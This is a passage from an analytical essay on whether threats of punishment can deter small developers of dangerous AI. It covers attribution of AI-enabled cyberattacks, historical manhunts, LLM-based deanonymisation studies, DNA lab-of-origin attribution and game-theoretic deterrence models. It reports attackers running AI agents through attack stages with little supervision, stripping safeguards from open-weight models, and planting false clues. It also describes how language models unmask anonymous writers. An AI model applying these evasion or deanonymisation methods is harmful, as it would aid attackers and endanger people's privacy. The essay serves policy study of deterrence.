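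Intelligence agencies sometimes trace an attacker but keep the finding secret to protect their methods, so the true rate of attribution may be higher than the public record suggests. But an attribution that stays secret does little to deter other small developers.

Egan and Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in February 2026 that the US government was poorly equipped to fill these gaps and had "no systematic way" to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because it happened on Anthropic's platform, but Egan and Nie expect the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. They are particularly worried about open-weight models, because well-resourced attackers can remove their safeguards.

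They propose an AI Security Review Board modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was set up in 2022 and investigated how Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's cloud and read US government email. The new board would have full-time experts instead of part-time members, and the power to demand documents, which the earlier board lacked. The Trump administration dissolved the earlier board in early 2025.

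Such a board would have helped in the Hugging Face case, because it could have asked every large laboratory to search its records. It would also give the government a better count of AI-enabled attacks, including those that victims prefer not to publicise. It would do less against the three friends, since it couldn't demand documents from people it hadn't found, but it could still examine the victim's records and any captured servers.

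### Why skill has become a poor clue

Without a provider's records, investigators rely more on how an attacker works. In the past, a long, careful intrusion using many methods suggested a government or a well-funded gang, which shortened the list of suspects. Anthropic's investigators reported in September 2026 that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. Lone criminals and a hacktivist had run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people.

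An earlier Anthropic study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), published on 3 June, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An investigator would therefore learn almost nothing about an intruder's skill from the number of techniques used.

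The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, how much the AI helped and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of the study, acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. It also reports a correlation of only 0.28 between the user's technical skill and the rest of the score, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation.

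The use of AI deep inside a victim's network was more informative. Only 54 of the 832 users had Claude help them move between machines after breaking in, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. But more users were asking for help with such work by the end of the year, so this clue may soon lose its value too. The 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers had built a system that let the AI carry out one stage after another with little supervision, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

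These results are only indirect evidence about attribution, because the study measured how dangerous users were and didn't test whether anyone could identify them. Anthropic had caught all 832 users and chose them from a larger group because it had detailed information on what they did. The sample couldn't include anyone who used only a model on their own hardware. Still, if AI lets beginners who got caught work much like experts, it seems likely to do the same for those who didn't.

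Shared tools make attacks even harder to trace. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using Artex against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. Anyone can download tools of this kind, and Google has seen both criminals and suspected Chinese spies experiment with them. When attackers all use the same program, the traces it leaves identify the program but reveal little else. Investigators would have to look for what the users added, such as the instructions they wrote or the targets they chose.

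### A blind test

Solved cases don't show how often investigators would succeed, because nobody knows how many cases go unsolved. A controlled test could give a much better estimate. The organisers would stage attacks on realistic copies of company networks and keep a sealed record of who carried out each one and how. Human hackers would carry out some of the attacks with ordinary scripts. The other attacks would use a commercial model, an open-weight model on private hardware, or a model the investigators had never seen.

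The investigators would receive the evidence a real victim would have, and could ask pretend AI companies, banks and network providers for records. They would then have to say whether AI was involved and name the model and the operator, or admit that they didn't know. The scoring should penalise wrong names heavily to discourage guessing. The attackers should earn a prize for staying hidden and be free to work slowly, plant false clues and use stolen keys. Otherwise the test would measure how well investigators catch careless attackers.

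Real incidents could supply some of the cases. When a laboratory discovers that its agents have entered somebody else's system, it should immediately tell the victim everything needed to stop the damage. It could also let a separate team that doesn't know about the admission try to identify the source from the victim's records alone. This would show how much identifying the source depended on the laboratory coming forward.

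A fairly small test with staged attacks could show whether the threat of punishment is too weak. Suppose that investigators can connect half of the machines they trace to a person, and that courts convict half of those people. To reach the 10 percent chance of punishment in the earlier example, investigators would have to trace 40 percent of attacks to the right machine. At that rate, they would fail six times in a row less than 5 percent of the time (0.6^6), so six straight failures against privately run models would be strong evidence that the threat was too weak. Estimating a success rate of about 40 percent to within 12 percentage points would take around 60 staged attacks.

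## Whether the person behind a machine can be identified

Police who trace an attack to a computer still have to find out who was using it. The computer may be a server rented under a false name or a hacked hospital machine. If it is a home PC shared by three friends, each can say that one of the others did it.

The blind-test example assumed that investigators could connect half of the machines they trace to a person, and that courts would convict half of those people. If investigators could name a person for only one machine in ten, even perfect tracing would give a 5 percent chance of punishment, half of the 10 percent required in the example. To reach 10 percent, they would have to name the right person behind at least one machine in five.

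### Four people who hid

Nobody has measured that fraction for AI-enabled attacks. Older cases give some idea of how long people can stay hidden and how investigators find them.

| Hidden person | First known act | When a name emerged | Time | What led to the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Unabomber | May 1978 | Early 1996 | Nearly 18 years | His family recognised his writing |
| Sender of the anthrax letters | September 2001 | 2008, according to the FBI | About 7 years | Laboratory evidence and a huge conventional investigation |
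| LockBit's leader | September 2019 | May 2024 | 4 years 8 months | The name followed a police takeover of the gang's systems |
| Bitcoin's inventor | 2008 | Not yet | 18 years so far | Many theories, no proof |

Ted Kaczynski, whom the FBI called the Unabomber, placed or mailed 16 bombs that killed three people and injured 23, according to Good Morning America. The FBI offered a $1 million reward and received more than 50,000 tips. The BBC's *The Unabomber's ego may have led to his downfall* (2026) describes a list of 200 serious suspects. Agents constantly watched five of them in Northern California, while Kaczynski was living in a cabin in Montana.

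In 1995 Kaczynski demanded that newspapers publish his 35,000-word attack on modern technology. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that the FBI hoped publication would lead to him, and it did. His brother's wife, Linda Patrik, recognized ideas from his letters. According to Time (2013), his brother approached the FBI through a lawyer in January 1996, and agents compared writing samples and arrested Kaczynski on 3 April.

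In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Over seven years, an FBI task force spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and interviewed thousands of witnesses on six continents, KUNC (2011) reported. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

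Part of that evidence was genetic, and linked the spores to a flask that Ivins looked after. The National Research Council reviewed the reliability of the FBI's methods and the scientific conclusions it drew from them. It found that science alone "does not establish" the source of the anthrax, as the headline of the National Academies' news release put it. This doesn't clear Ivins, because the FBI also relied on other kinds of evidence. But even a perfect match to the flask, like a match to a computer, would not have identified the person responsible, since other people in the laboratory could use the flask too.

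The LockBit gang, which rented its extortion software to other criminals, came back within a week of a police operation in 2024. Its leader, who called himself LockBitSupp, was so sure of his anonymity that he offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. According to TechInformed, the police operation exposed weaknesses in the gang's own security. Three months later, the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) named the leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Saggin (2024) noted in *Lockbit Ransomware Group Leader Unmasked, But Remains At Large* that he was still free.

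Bitcoin's inventor used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and disappeared in 2011. By April 2026, people had proposed more than 100 candidates. That month, Carreyrou and Freedman's *My quest to solve Bitcoin's great mystery* argued at length that Satoshi is the British cryptographer Adam Back, who denies it. Analysts attribute about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth around $89 billion in October, to Satoshi, and Hindustan Times' *Satoshi Nakamoto* reports that they have never moved. Moving some of them would be the best proof of identity.

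Satoshi's case probably makes hiding look easier than it is. He wasn't wanted for a bombing, and most of the people looking for him were journalists and enthusiasts, who couldn't search a house or demand a company's records.

### Mistakes, informants, money and a wish to be heard

Each new offense gives investigators another chance to identify the offender. If each bomb had carried an independent 5 percent chance of leaving a decisive clue, 16 bombs would have given the FBI a 56 percent chance of getting at least one, compared with 5 percent for a single bomb. LockBit also had to deal with over 2,500 victims, according to Cybersecurity Help, and with the criminals who rented its software. A developer who releases one model and stops gives investigators much less evidence.

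Kaczynski worked alone, but his family still had letters that could help identify him. The three friends are more exposed because each of them knows what the other two did, and a reward could tempt any of them to inform. The United States offered up to $10 million for information about Khoroshev. An offender who makes money also risks being identified when he collects and spends it. Satoshi seems never to have used his fortune, but very few criminals would be able to do the same.

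The wish to be heard may be the most useful weakness for identifying an anonymous developer. Satoshi had to explain Bitcoin to attract users, and those explanations are still the main evidence about who he is. Careless experimenters often want recognition, and believers in a mission may want to persuade the world that their AI is good, so both are likely to tell somebody. A loner who wants only destruction might not, although Kaczynski was a destructive loner and still insisted that his 35,000-word manifesto be published.

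Even when investigators succeed, the delay weakens the threat of punishment. The earlier prison sentence example assumed a person who counts each year as 80 percent as bad as the year before. A punishment that begins after LockBitSupp's delay of 4 years and 8 months feels about 35 percent as bad to that person as an immediate one. After Kaczynski's delay of 18 years, it feels less than 2 percent as bad.

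### Five suspects or twenty thousand

Small developers are also harder to identify than states because there could be so many of them. In a hypothetical case, a forensic test such as a comparison of coding habits flags the guilty party 90 percent of the time and any given innocent suspect 0.1 percent of the time. Exactly one suspect is guilty, and investigators have no other evidence.

| | 5 suspect states | 20,000 possible developers |
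|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspects | 4 | 19,999 |
| Innocent suspects the test flags, on average | 0.004 | 20 |
| Guilty suspects the test flags, on average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a flagged suspect is guilty | 99.6% | 4.3% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. But when guilty people are rare among the suspects, even a small error rate produces more false matches than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If the culprit isn't on the list, every match is false.

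A match among 20,000 people is still useful because it leaves about 21 to investigate, few enough for detectives to check where each person was and whom they paid. A second test with the same error rates would leave only 0.02 innocent people on average, and someone who matched on both tests would be guilty about 98 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two programmers who learned from the same textbook might match on both their code and their comments.

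Investigators relying on a single test would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 2.2 million to be right 99 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a test's rate is that low, they would need to make between six and seven million comparisons with innocent people without a single false match.

The search for Satoshi shows how this goes wrong. Carreyrou became suspicious of Back after watching him squirm in a documentary, and then looked for phrases that Back and Satoshi shared. The Daily Beast's *Bitcoin's Mystery Creator May Have Been Busted by a Hyphen* describes how the investigation began with about 600 people from old mailing lists. Over several rounds, it removed everyone who lacked one of Satoshi's habits, such as putting two spaces between sentences or confusing "it's" with "its", until only Back remained.

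That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six filters that each let through a random third of people would leave an average of 0.8 people out of 600. Even if Satoshi had never been on the lists, there would be a 56 percent chance of at least one person remaining. The count of hyphenation errors is better evidence. Back shared 67 of Satoshi's 325 errors, and the next closest person shared 38. But someone has to come first in any ranking, and in a test by the linguist Florian Cafiero, Back scored almost the same as Hal Finney, another early Bitcoin user, according to Unchained. Cafiero called his result inconclusive. Roberts (2026), in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, thinks confirmation bias misled the reporter.

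Other comparisons of writing style have pointed to different people. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, one ranked Craig Wright highly, although a British court ruled in 2024 that he was not Satoshi and had forged documents on a large scale. In November 2026 an amateur used AI to compare Satoshi's writing with that of 65 well-known Bitcoin figures, and the result pointed to Elon Musk. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that he presented this as a hypothesis rather than proof.

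### Unmasking writers with language models

Language models can now do this kind of search far more cheaply than a journalist can. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each user had written and let it search the web. At a cost of $1 to $4 per person, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest.

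Their second experiment instead started with known people and searched for their anonymous accounts. The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model first summarised what each user had revealed about their life. Software then picked the 100 summaries most similar to a given LinkedIn profile, and a second model chose the most likely match or declined to choose. A stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. By accepting only high scores, the researchers could trade recall (the share of findable people whom the system finds) for precision (the share of its answers that are right).

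The system found 54 percent of the people at 90 percent precision and 45 percent at 99 percent precision. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent at 99 percent precision. In a separate comparison of pool sizes, recall at 90 percent precision fell only from 68 to 55 percent as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 users. The researchers extrapolate that it would be about 45 percent with a million users.

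These results look much better than the 4 percent in the illustration, but every person in the second experiment had a matching account to find. Police looking for a small developer wouldn't know whether their suspect had ever posted anything. Lermen and colleagues studied this problem by splitting Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile. They reported that a version of their system could find about 9 percent of the people who had a match, at 90 percent precision, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find.

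There is some reason to doubt that last figure. With so few right answers, 90 percent precision requires the system to give a false name in no more than about one in a million of the hopeless searches. The researchers tested only about 5,000 of these, so they must have seen no false names at that setting. That result is compatible with a true error rate as high as 0.06 percent, which would reduce precision to about 1.5 percent. Such a match should not be used to justify an arrest until someone has run a much larger test.

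The people in the Hacker News experiments were also easier to identify than most, because they had publicly linked their accounts and so had no reason to be careful about what else they revealed. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their measured recall may therefore be too high, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for other people.

People who have written more online are much easier to identify. In an experiment with Reddit users who discussed films, the system found 3 percent of those who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their history, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A developer who has argued about AI online for years is therefore much easier to find than one who has only read what others wrote. Kaczynski might have escaped this kind of search, because the letters that gave him away were with his family and not on the internet.

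### Tracing DNA to a laboratory

Biologists have worked on a similar problem since the anthrax investigation, which took almost a decade and cost $100 million according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*. Laboratories develop habits in how they engineer DNA, such as which genetic parts they use and how they join them, and software can learn to recognise these habits. If an AI ever helps someone design a pathogen, they may be among the best available evidence of who made it.

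Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 engineered sequences from 2,230 laboratories. It named the right laboratory 48 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random guessing. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* reports that a later system by Alley and colleagues reached 70 percent among more than 1,000 laboratories. Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, introduced PlasmidHawk, which reached 76 percent. It can also identify the stretches of DNA that produced the match, evidence that an expert witness could explain to a jury far more easily than the output of a neural network.

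For investigators, a short list of laboratories may be enough. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo and Soares, 2021) describes a model that ranked the right laboratory in its top ten 90 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time when it used only a tenth of the sequences. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best entries in that public competition beat earlier models by about 10 percentage points. It also scores the entries on how confidently they could rule laboratories out, which is probably more useful than naming one. Ruling out 99 percent of 20,000 laboratories would leave 200, few enough for the police to visit.

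All these systems choose among laboratories whose work is already in their data. Crook and colleagues note that unpublished, industrial, government or amateur work is often harder to attribute, and a small developer's first attempt would be both unpublished and amateur. The software would either find no good match or name the laboratory whose methods the developer had copied. Even a correct match would identify only a laboratory, which may employ forty people, rather than an individual.

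### Does AI help the hunter or the hunted?

An investigator could run the Hacker News type of search on 20,000 suspects for between $20,000 and $80,000. Human detectives, spending several hours on each suspect, would need decades of working time. Records also last, so a person who hides successfully in 2026 could still be identified with the methods available in 2036. Satoshi's emails to an early collaborator became public only in 2024, some fifteen years after he wrote them.

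AI can also make its user harder to identify. Code and messages written by an AI show fewer of the user's habits. If many people design DNA with the same AI tool, their designs may look alike, as attacks already do when hackers share a program. Software can rewrite a person's text to remove clues to their identity, although Lermen and colleagues cite research finding that revealing details often survive. Using AI in place of human helpers also leaves fewer people who might reveal the user's identity.

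Companies can make it harder for anyone to unmask their users, for example by limiting bulk downloads of posts or by having their models refuse to identify people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would work well, because each step of the process looks like innocent summarising or searching. These measures protect dissidents and abuse victims, but also the rare dangerous developer. A government could keep the protection for ordinary users and still let police run searches with a court's permission.

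On present evidence, AI helps investigators most with people who have written a lot in public and haven't tried very hard to hide, which describes many careless experimenters and some believers. A person trying to stay hidden gains most from AI if he works alone, writes little and attacks once. So AI may well raise the average chance of identification while lowering it for the developers who worry Bostrom most.

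### What a court needs and what a spy can use

British and American criminal courts convict only if prosecutors prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges avoid putting a number on this standard, but a 4 percent match falls far short of it, and a jury would hesitate at 80 percent. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. An intelligence service has no fixed threshold. It tells ministers how confident it is, and they decide whether that is enough for the action they are considering.

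Different actions need different amounts of evidence. A weak match may justify checking public records about 21 people. In Kaczynski's case, his brother's suspicions and the writing samples only had to help agents get a search warrant, and the search of his cabin then produced physical evidence such as bomb parts.

Governments can also punish people they can't put on trial. On the day they named Khoroshev, the United States, Britain and Australia froze his assets and banned him from entering. The Record's *LockbitSupp identified as Dmitry Khoroshev and indicted for ransomware crimes* reports that an American indictment accused him of 26 crimes, but a jury has yet to hear the case. Sanctions may do little to a man who stays in Russia. They would hurt the three friends much more, since their savings and jobs are in a country that enforces the sanctions.

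A government may also know who is responsible but be unable to imprison him because the evidence is secret. An intelligence service that learned a developer's name from an informant or a tapped line may refuse to let a defence lawyer examine the source, and the prosecution may then collapse. Acting on a lower standard of proof would make punishment more likely for guilty and innocent people alike, and innocent people have fewer ways to clear their names when the evidence is secret.

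### A test with people who are trying to hide

Experiments so far have mostly used people who weren't hiding. A better one would pay volunteers to run a harmless server anonymously for several months, with a bonus for each month that nobody identifies them. Half the volunteers, and half the teams of investigators looking for them, would have AI tools. Comparing the four combinations would show which side gains more from AI. With about 93 volunteers in each group, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the identification rate from 50 to 30 percent.

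The investigators would start with the right machine, so the result would show how often they can identify the person behind it, a rate the blind test assumed. If they named the right volunteer less than a fifth of the time, the chance of punishment could not reach the 10 percent in the example, however well others traced the machines, unless courts convicted more than half of those named. If they named the right volunteer most of the time and almost never named a wrong one, the argument for punishment would be much stronger than the Unabomber and Satoshi cases suggest.

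In some cases, the list of suspects should leave out the culprit, to show how often the teams accuse somebody anyway. Some volunteers should act once and others many times, to show how much repetition helps the investigators. The organisers could also offer the volunteers' friends and relatives a reward, say $5,000, for calling a telephone number to turn them in. If this worked better than the software, police would know to spend their money on rewards.

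## Whether deterrence theory made for states fits individuals

Even if investigators could always identify the attacker, threats might not deter individuals the way they seem to have deterred nuclear-armed states. Governments use Cold War ideas when they discuss deterring hackers, and may well do the same with small developers of dangerous AI. But those ideas assume a great deal about both sides, and a few people working from home are very different from a state like the Soviet Union.

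### What worried the Cold War theorists

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Glenn Snyder did much of the early work on nuclear deterrence around 1960. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, credit Schelling with explaining the logic of deterrence and why it helps to commit to a threat in advance. A state won't attack if it expects the harm from retaliation (S) to exceed its gain from the attack (G). This is the inequality p × S > G, where the probability of retaliation (p) is close to 1 if the victim knows who attacked and is willing to respond.

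Traditional deterrence theorists worried about whether a state would be willing to carry out its threats. If the Soviet Union had invaded West Germany, an American president who replied with nuclear weapons would have risked losing New York, so Soviet leaders might have doubted that he would do it. Schelling and Snyder both wrote about how to make such threats credible. They worried less about identifying the attacker, because a missile could be traced to its launch site.

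A threat to punish small developers is easy to make credible, because they usually can't retaliate as a state could. They have no reason to doubt that a court would imprison them if the police caught them. An exception would be a developer who had set an AI to attack if they were arrested, which might deter the police. Otherwise, the difficulty is finding out who is responsible, which classical deterrence theory could usually assume was known.

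*The Cyber Deterrence Problem* examines whether the conventional deterrence framework still applies even to states, now that skilled hackers can threaten their strategic assets.

### Six conditions, four kinds of developer

Nuclear deterrence relied on at least six conditions. Small developers meet some of them, depending on what they want.

| Condition | Profit-seeking criminal | Omnicidal actor | Careless experimenter | Believer in a mission |
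|---|---|---|---|---|
| The punisher knows who the opponent is | In part | Fails if they attack once | In part | In part |
| The opponent has something to lose | Holds | Fails if they expect to die | Holds | In part |
| The opponent hears the threat | Holds | Holds | Often fails | In part |
| Refraining is safe | Holds | Holds | In part | Fails if they fear a worse AI |
| The two sides deal with each other repeatedly | Holds | Fails | In part | Fails |
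| The punisher survives | Holds | Fails if the attack succeeds | Usually holds | Usually holds |

American planners knew their opponent, so they could study Soviet leaders and fit their threats to what those leaders valued. Hurel and Mott, in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, also recommend tailoring strategies to particular actors, but nobody can tailor a threat to a developer they have never heard of. A law can still threaten whoever commits an act, as laws against murder do, but then the police have to identify the person afterwards. They have a fair chance with an experimenter who uses a real name, a believer who wants an audience, or a criminal who strikes repeatedly. Some hidden attackers also reveal what they value. An extortionist has to make a demand, and a government can ban victims from paying without knowing who sent it. A ban on payment doesn't deter someone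 who only wants destruction, because they make no demand.

Deterrence depends on the target having something to lose. States have cities, armies and leaders who want to stay in power, and most criminals and experimenters have savings, families and years of freedom. Someone who believes in the project may care more about it than about avoiding prison, but if the police can find the machines, they can threaten the project by seizing them.

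Deterrence requires a threat that the opponent hears. According to Siebens and Pytlak (2025) in *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, both sides need similar ideas of what the threat forbids, and the target must believe that the punisher is able and willing to carry it out. They complain that governments rarely specify which cyberattacks they would treat as armed attacks, so attackers keep probing to find out. A law against "dangerous" AI would have the same fault if it left the word undefined. Unlike a thief, who knows that theft is illegal, an experimenter may never suspect that the law covers a hobby project.

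Governments can also try to deter attacks by advertising their ability to retaliate. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who can signal this ability but can't reliably tell who attacked. In some equilibria (outcomes where neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy), signalling deters the attacker. The police might therefore benefit from publicising their skill at tracing AI to its developers. Small developers couldn't easily check the claim, but they would notice a long run of unsolved attacks.

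Deterrence requires that people who comply be safe, and criminal law usually meets this condition better than international politics does. A person who decides not to steal can expect the police to leave him alone, while a state that disarms can only hope that its rivals won't attack. An experimenter who has already built something illegal may be punished even if he hands it over, unless the law promises leniency for doing so. Someone who expects another person's AI to kill everyone doesn't think refraining is safe, whatever the government promises.

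**Repeated dealings.** The superpowers faced each other for more than forty years and could learn from each crisis. Courts mostly deal with a different offender each time, but the public stays the same, so one conviction can warn thousands of people. Criminals who strike often can also learn from their own close calls. But an omnicidal actor or a believer may need only one release. Slides on Baliga and colleagues' model, published by the research company NSI (2019), list as an open question how strategy changes when each weapon works only once.

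Deterrence requires a punisher who can survive an attack. Nuclear states put missiles on submarines so that they could retaliate after losing their cities. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at or with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, worry that an AI breakthrough could stop the United States from responding to an attack. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate because replacing a single system is so slow. For example, builders started on the first of a new class of missile submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031.

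Courts have no equivalent of the missile submarines that let some states retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Ordinary fraud and most accidents leave the courts intact, but an attack might prevent a trial, even if the judges survived, by destroying police records and the evidence held by network companies.

### Do the worst attacks get the best investigations?

Lindsay (2015) argued in *Tipping the Scales* that attribution improves as the stakes rise, because victims of serious attacks try harder to find out who was responsible. A shop that loses $500 to a fraudster may do nothing, whereas the FBI spent more than 600,000 hours investigating the anthrax letters.

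If Lindsay is right, p rises with the damage. This partly makes up for the ceiling on S, which prevents punishment from rising in proportion to the harm. Suppose the punishment is as bad for a criminal as losing $10 million. A $100,000 theft with a 0.5 percent chance of punishment carries an expected penalty of $50,000, so the criminal goes ahead. A $1 million theft that prompts a huge investigation and has a 20 percent chance of punishment carries an expected penalty of $2 million, so the same criminal avoids it.

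If Lindsay is right, the many small attacks that go unpunished would be poor evidence about whether threats can deter large ones. Siebens and Pytlak observe that severe cyberattacks have become less common while minor ones have multiplied, and suggest that attackers may expect consequences for the severe ones. This supports Lindsay only weakly, because severe attacks are also harder to carry out and most criminals have no use for them.

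His argument can apply even to an attack nobody has tried before, because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. Anyone planning to shut down the payment systems of a dozen countries can guess how many detectives would look for them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the attack leaves governments unable to investigate, and a 40 percent chance of punishment if they still can. The overall chance of punishment is 20 percent, twice the 10 percent needed in the earlier example with a $1 million gain. So the possibility that governments will be unable to investigate doesn't by itself make the threat of punishment useless.

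But more effort can't recover deleted evidence. The three friends put their model online seven months before the banks failed. If the hosting company deletes its access logs after 90 days, the logs from the upload would be gone by the time the banks failed. Generous and colleagues have a similar concern about biological weapons whose effects take a long time to appear.

The argument also assumes that attackers expect to cause serious harm. Careless experimenters don't foresee the harm, so they don't expect an investigation. Attackers who expect to kill everyone have no reason to fear one, because nobody would be left to investigate. Lindsay's point is therefore most useful against criminals, who can predict both the damage and the response.

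### Hiding behind a more likely suspect

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, hackers took sensitive data from American military networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Baliga and colleagues use this case to illustrate misidentification in their model, which has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all the available evidence, such as the targets, the servers and the style of the code. The signal makes some explanations more likely than others but may be wrong, so the defender can miss an attack, see one that didn't happen,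 or blame the wrong party.

After seeing the signal, the defender decides whom to punish, if anyone. The defender gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it punishes only when sufficiently sure. Each attacker compares the gain from attacking with the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. This is the comparison in the condition (p − q) × S > G from the discussion of stolen keys, where q is the chance of punishment for someone who does nothing.

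The model's main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose A and B are the only possible attackers, and the defender punishes only when more than 75 percent sure who attacked. A certain kind of trace appears in 60 percent of B's attacks and 10 percent of A's. If both attack equally often, an attack that leaves this trace has an 86 percent chance of being B's, and the defender punishes B. If A starts attacking three times as often, that chance falls to 67 percent and the defender does nothing, so B can attack more freely.

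Attackers sometimes deliberately direct suspicion at someone else. American officials said Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a natural suspect after hacking Sony Pictures. In the model, the best party to imitate is one that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify and easy to copy. A small developer could likewise imitate a well-known gang.

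Wolitzky told MIT News that if a country's first instinct was always to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. Similarly, if police assumed that every sophisticated AI attack came from a foreign government, the three friends could attack with impunity, and they would benefit from every attack that a government carried out.

### When better detection weakens the threat

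Detecting more attacks can encourage attackers, as it does in an example from Baliga and colleagues. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Three cases are equally likely: Israel has an opportunity to attack, Saudi Arabia has one, or neither does. Iran retaliates against a country only when it is more than 75 percent sure that the country attacked.

| Attacker | Iran notices nothing | Evidence points to Israel | Evidence points to Saudi Arabia |
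|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before Iran improves detection | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after Iran improves detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is conclusive, because an Israeli attack never produces it. Iran retaliates after either kind of evidence. This deters some attacks, so Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent.

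Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough to retaliate when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which makes Iran less sure about Israel too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia always attack. The chance of an attack rises from 43 to 67 percent, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

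This happens only because the newly detected attacks are so hard to identify. In the model, deterrence always improves if the defender detects more attacks of every kind and identifies them as accurately as before. Fewer false alarms also help.

Police could face Iran's problem if they had a new tool for spotting AI attacks run on private hardware. If such attacks resembled the work of a known criminal gang, each newly discovered case would weaken the evidence against the gang, and its members might become bolder. Under the model, the new cases would not weaken the evidence against anyone else if investigators could put them in a separate category of unknown origin. Detection would still be worthwhile if it allowed victims to repair the damage sooner.

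Very precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. In another of the model's examples, the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only one attacker uses. When the code is missing, the defender starts to suspect a false alarm and becomes less willing to punish, so the chance of an attack rises from 25 to 33 percent. Similarly, if juries got used to seeing an AI company's account logs in court, cases against people who ran models at home, where no such logs exist, might begin to look weak.

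### From a few suspects to thousands

Baliga and colleagues wrote mainly about rivalry between states, but their model allows any number of attackers. With thousands of attackers, the base-rate problem applies again, so the evidence has to be much more specific before the authorities are sure enough to act.

One developer's aggression does far less to reduce suspicion of the others when the group is large. If one of 20,000 equally suspect developers starts attacking three times as often, suspicion of each of the others falls by only about 0.01 percent. However, a large group can still provide cover. Suppose 10 committed attackers and 990 careless experimenters each cause similar incidents at the same rate. The attackers are responsible for 1 percent of the incidents. If threats stopped nine in ten of the experimenters, the attackers' share would rise to about 9 percent, and investigators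 would have more reason to treat each incident as deliberate.

A more basic difference is that the defender in the model knows who the possible attackers are and roughly how aggressive each one is, while a government lacks this information about small developers. A developer unknown to the government can attack without becoming a suspect, at least until an investigation identifies them. Adding more known suspects to the model doesn't capture this possibility.

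The model's results on commitment may be more useful. A defender deters more attacks if it commits in advance to punish after some signals more often than would seem worthwhile at the time. But after ambiguous signals, it may do better to commit to punishing less. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article on the same research, applies this caution to proposals to blame governments for every cyberattack from their territory. For individuals, a criminal law with a high standard of proof is roughly this kind of commitment.

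The extra threats should target the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. In the model, these are the ones whose attacks are easiest to attribute or who are close to changing their minds. Among small developers, they are probably criminals and experimenters with something to lose. Stronger threats against an omnicidal actor would achieve little, even though that person is the most dangerous.

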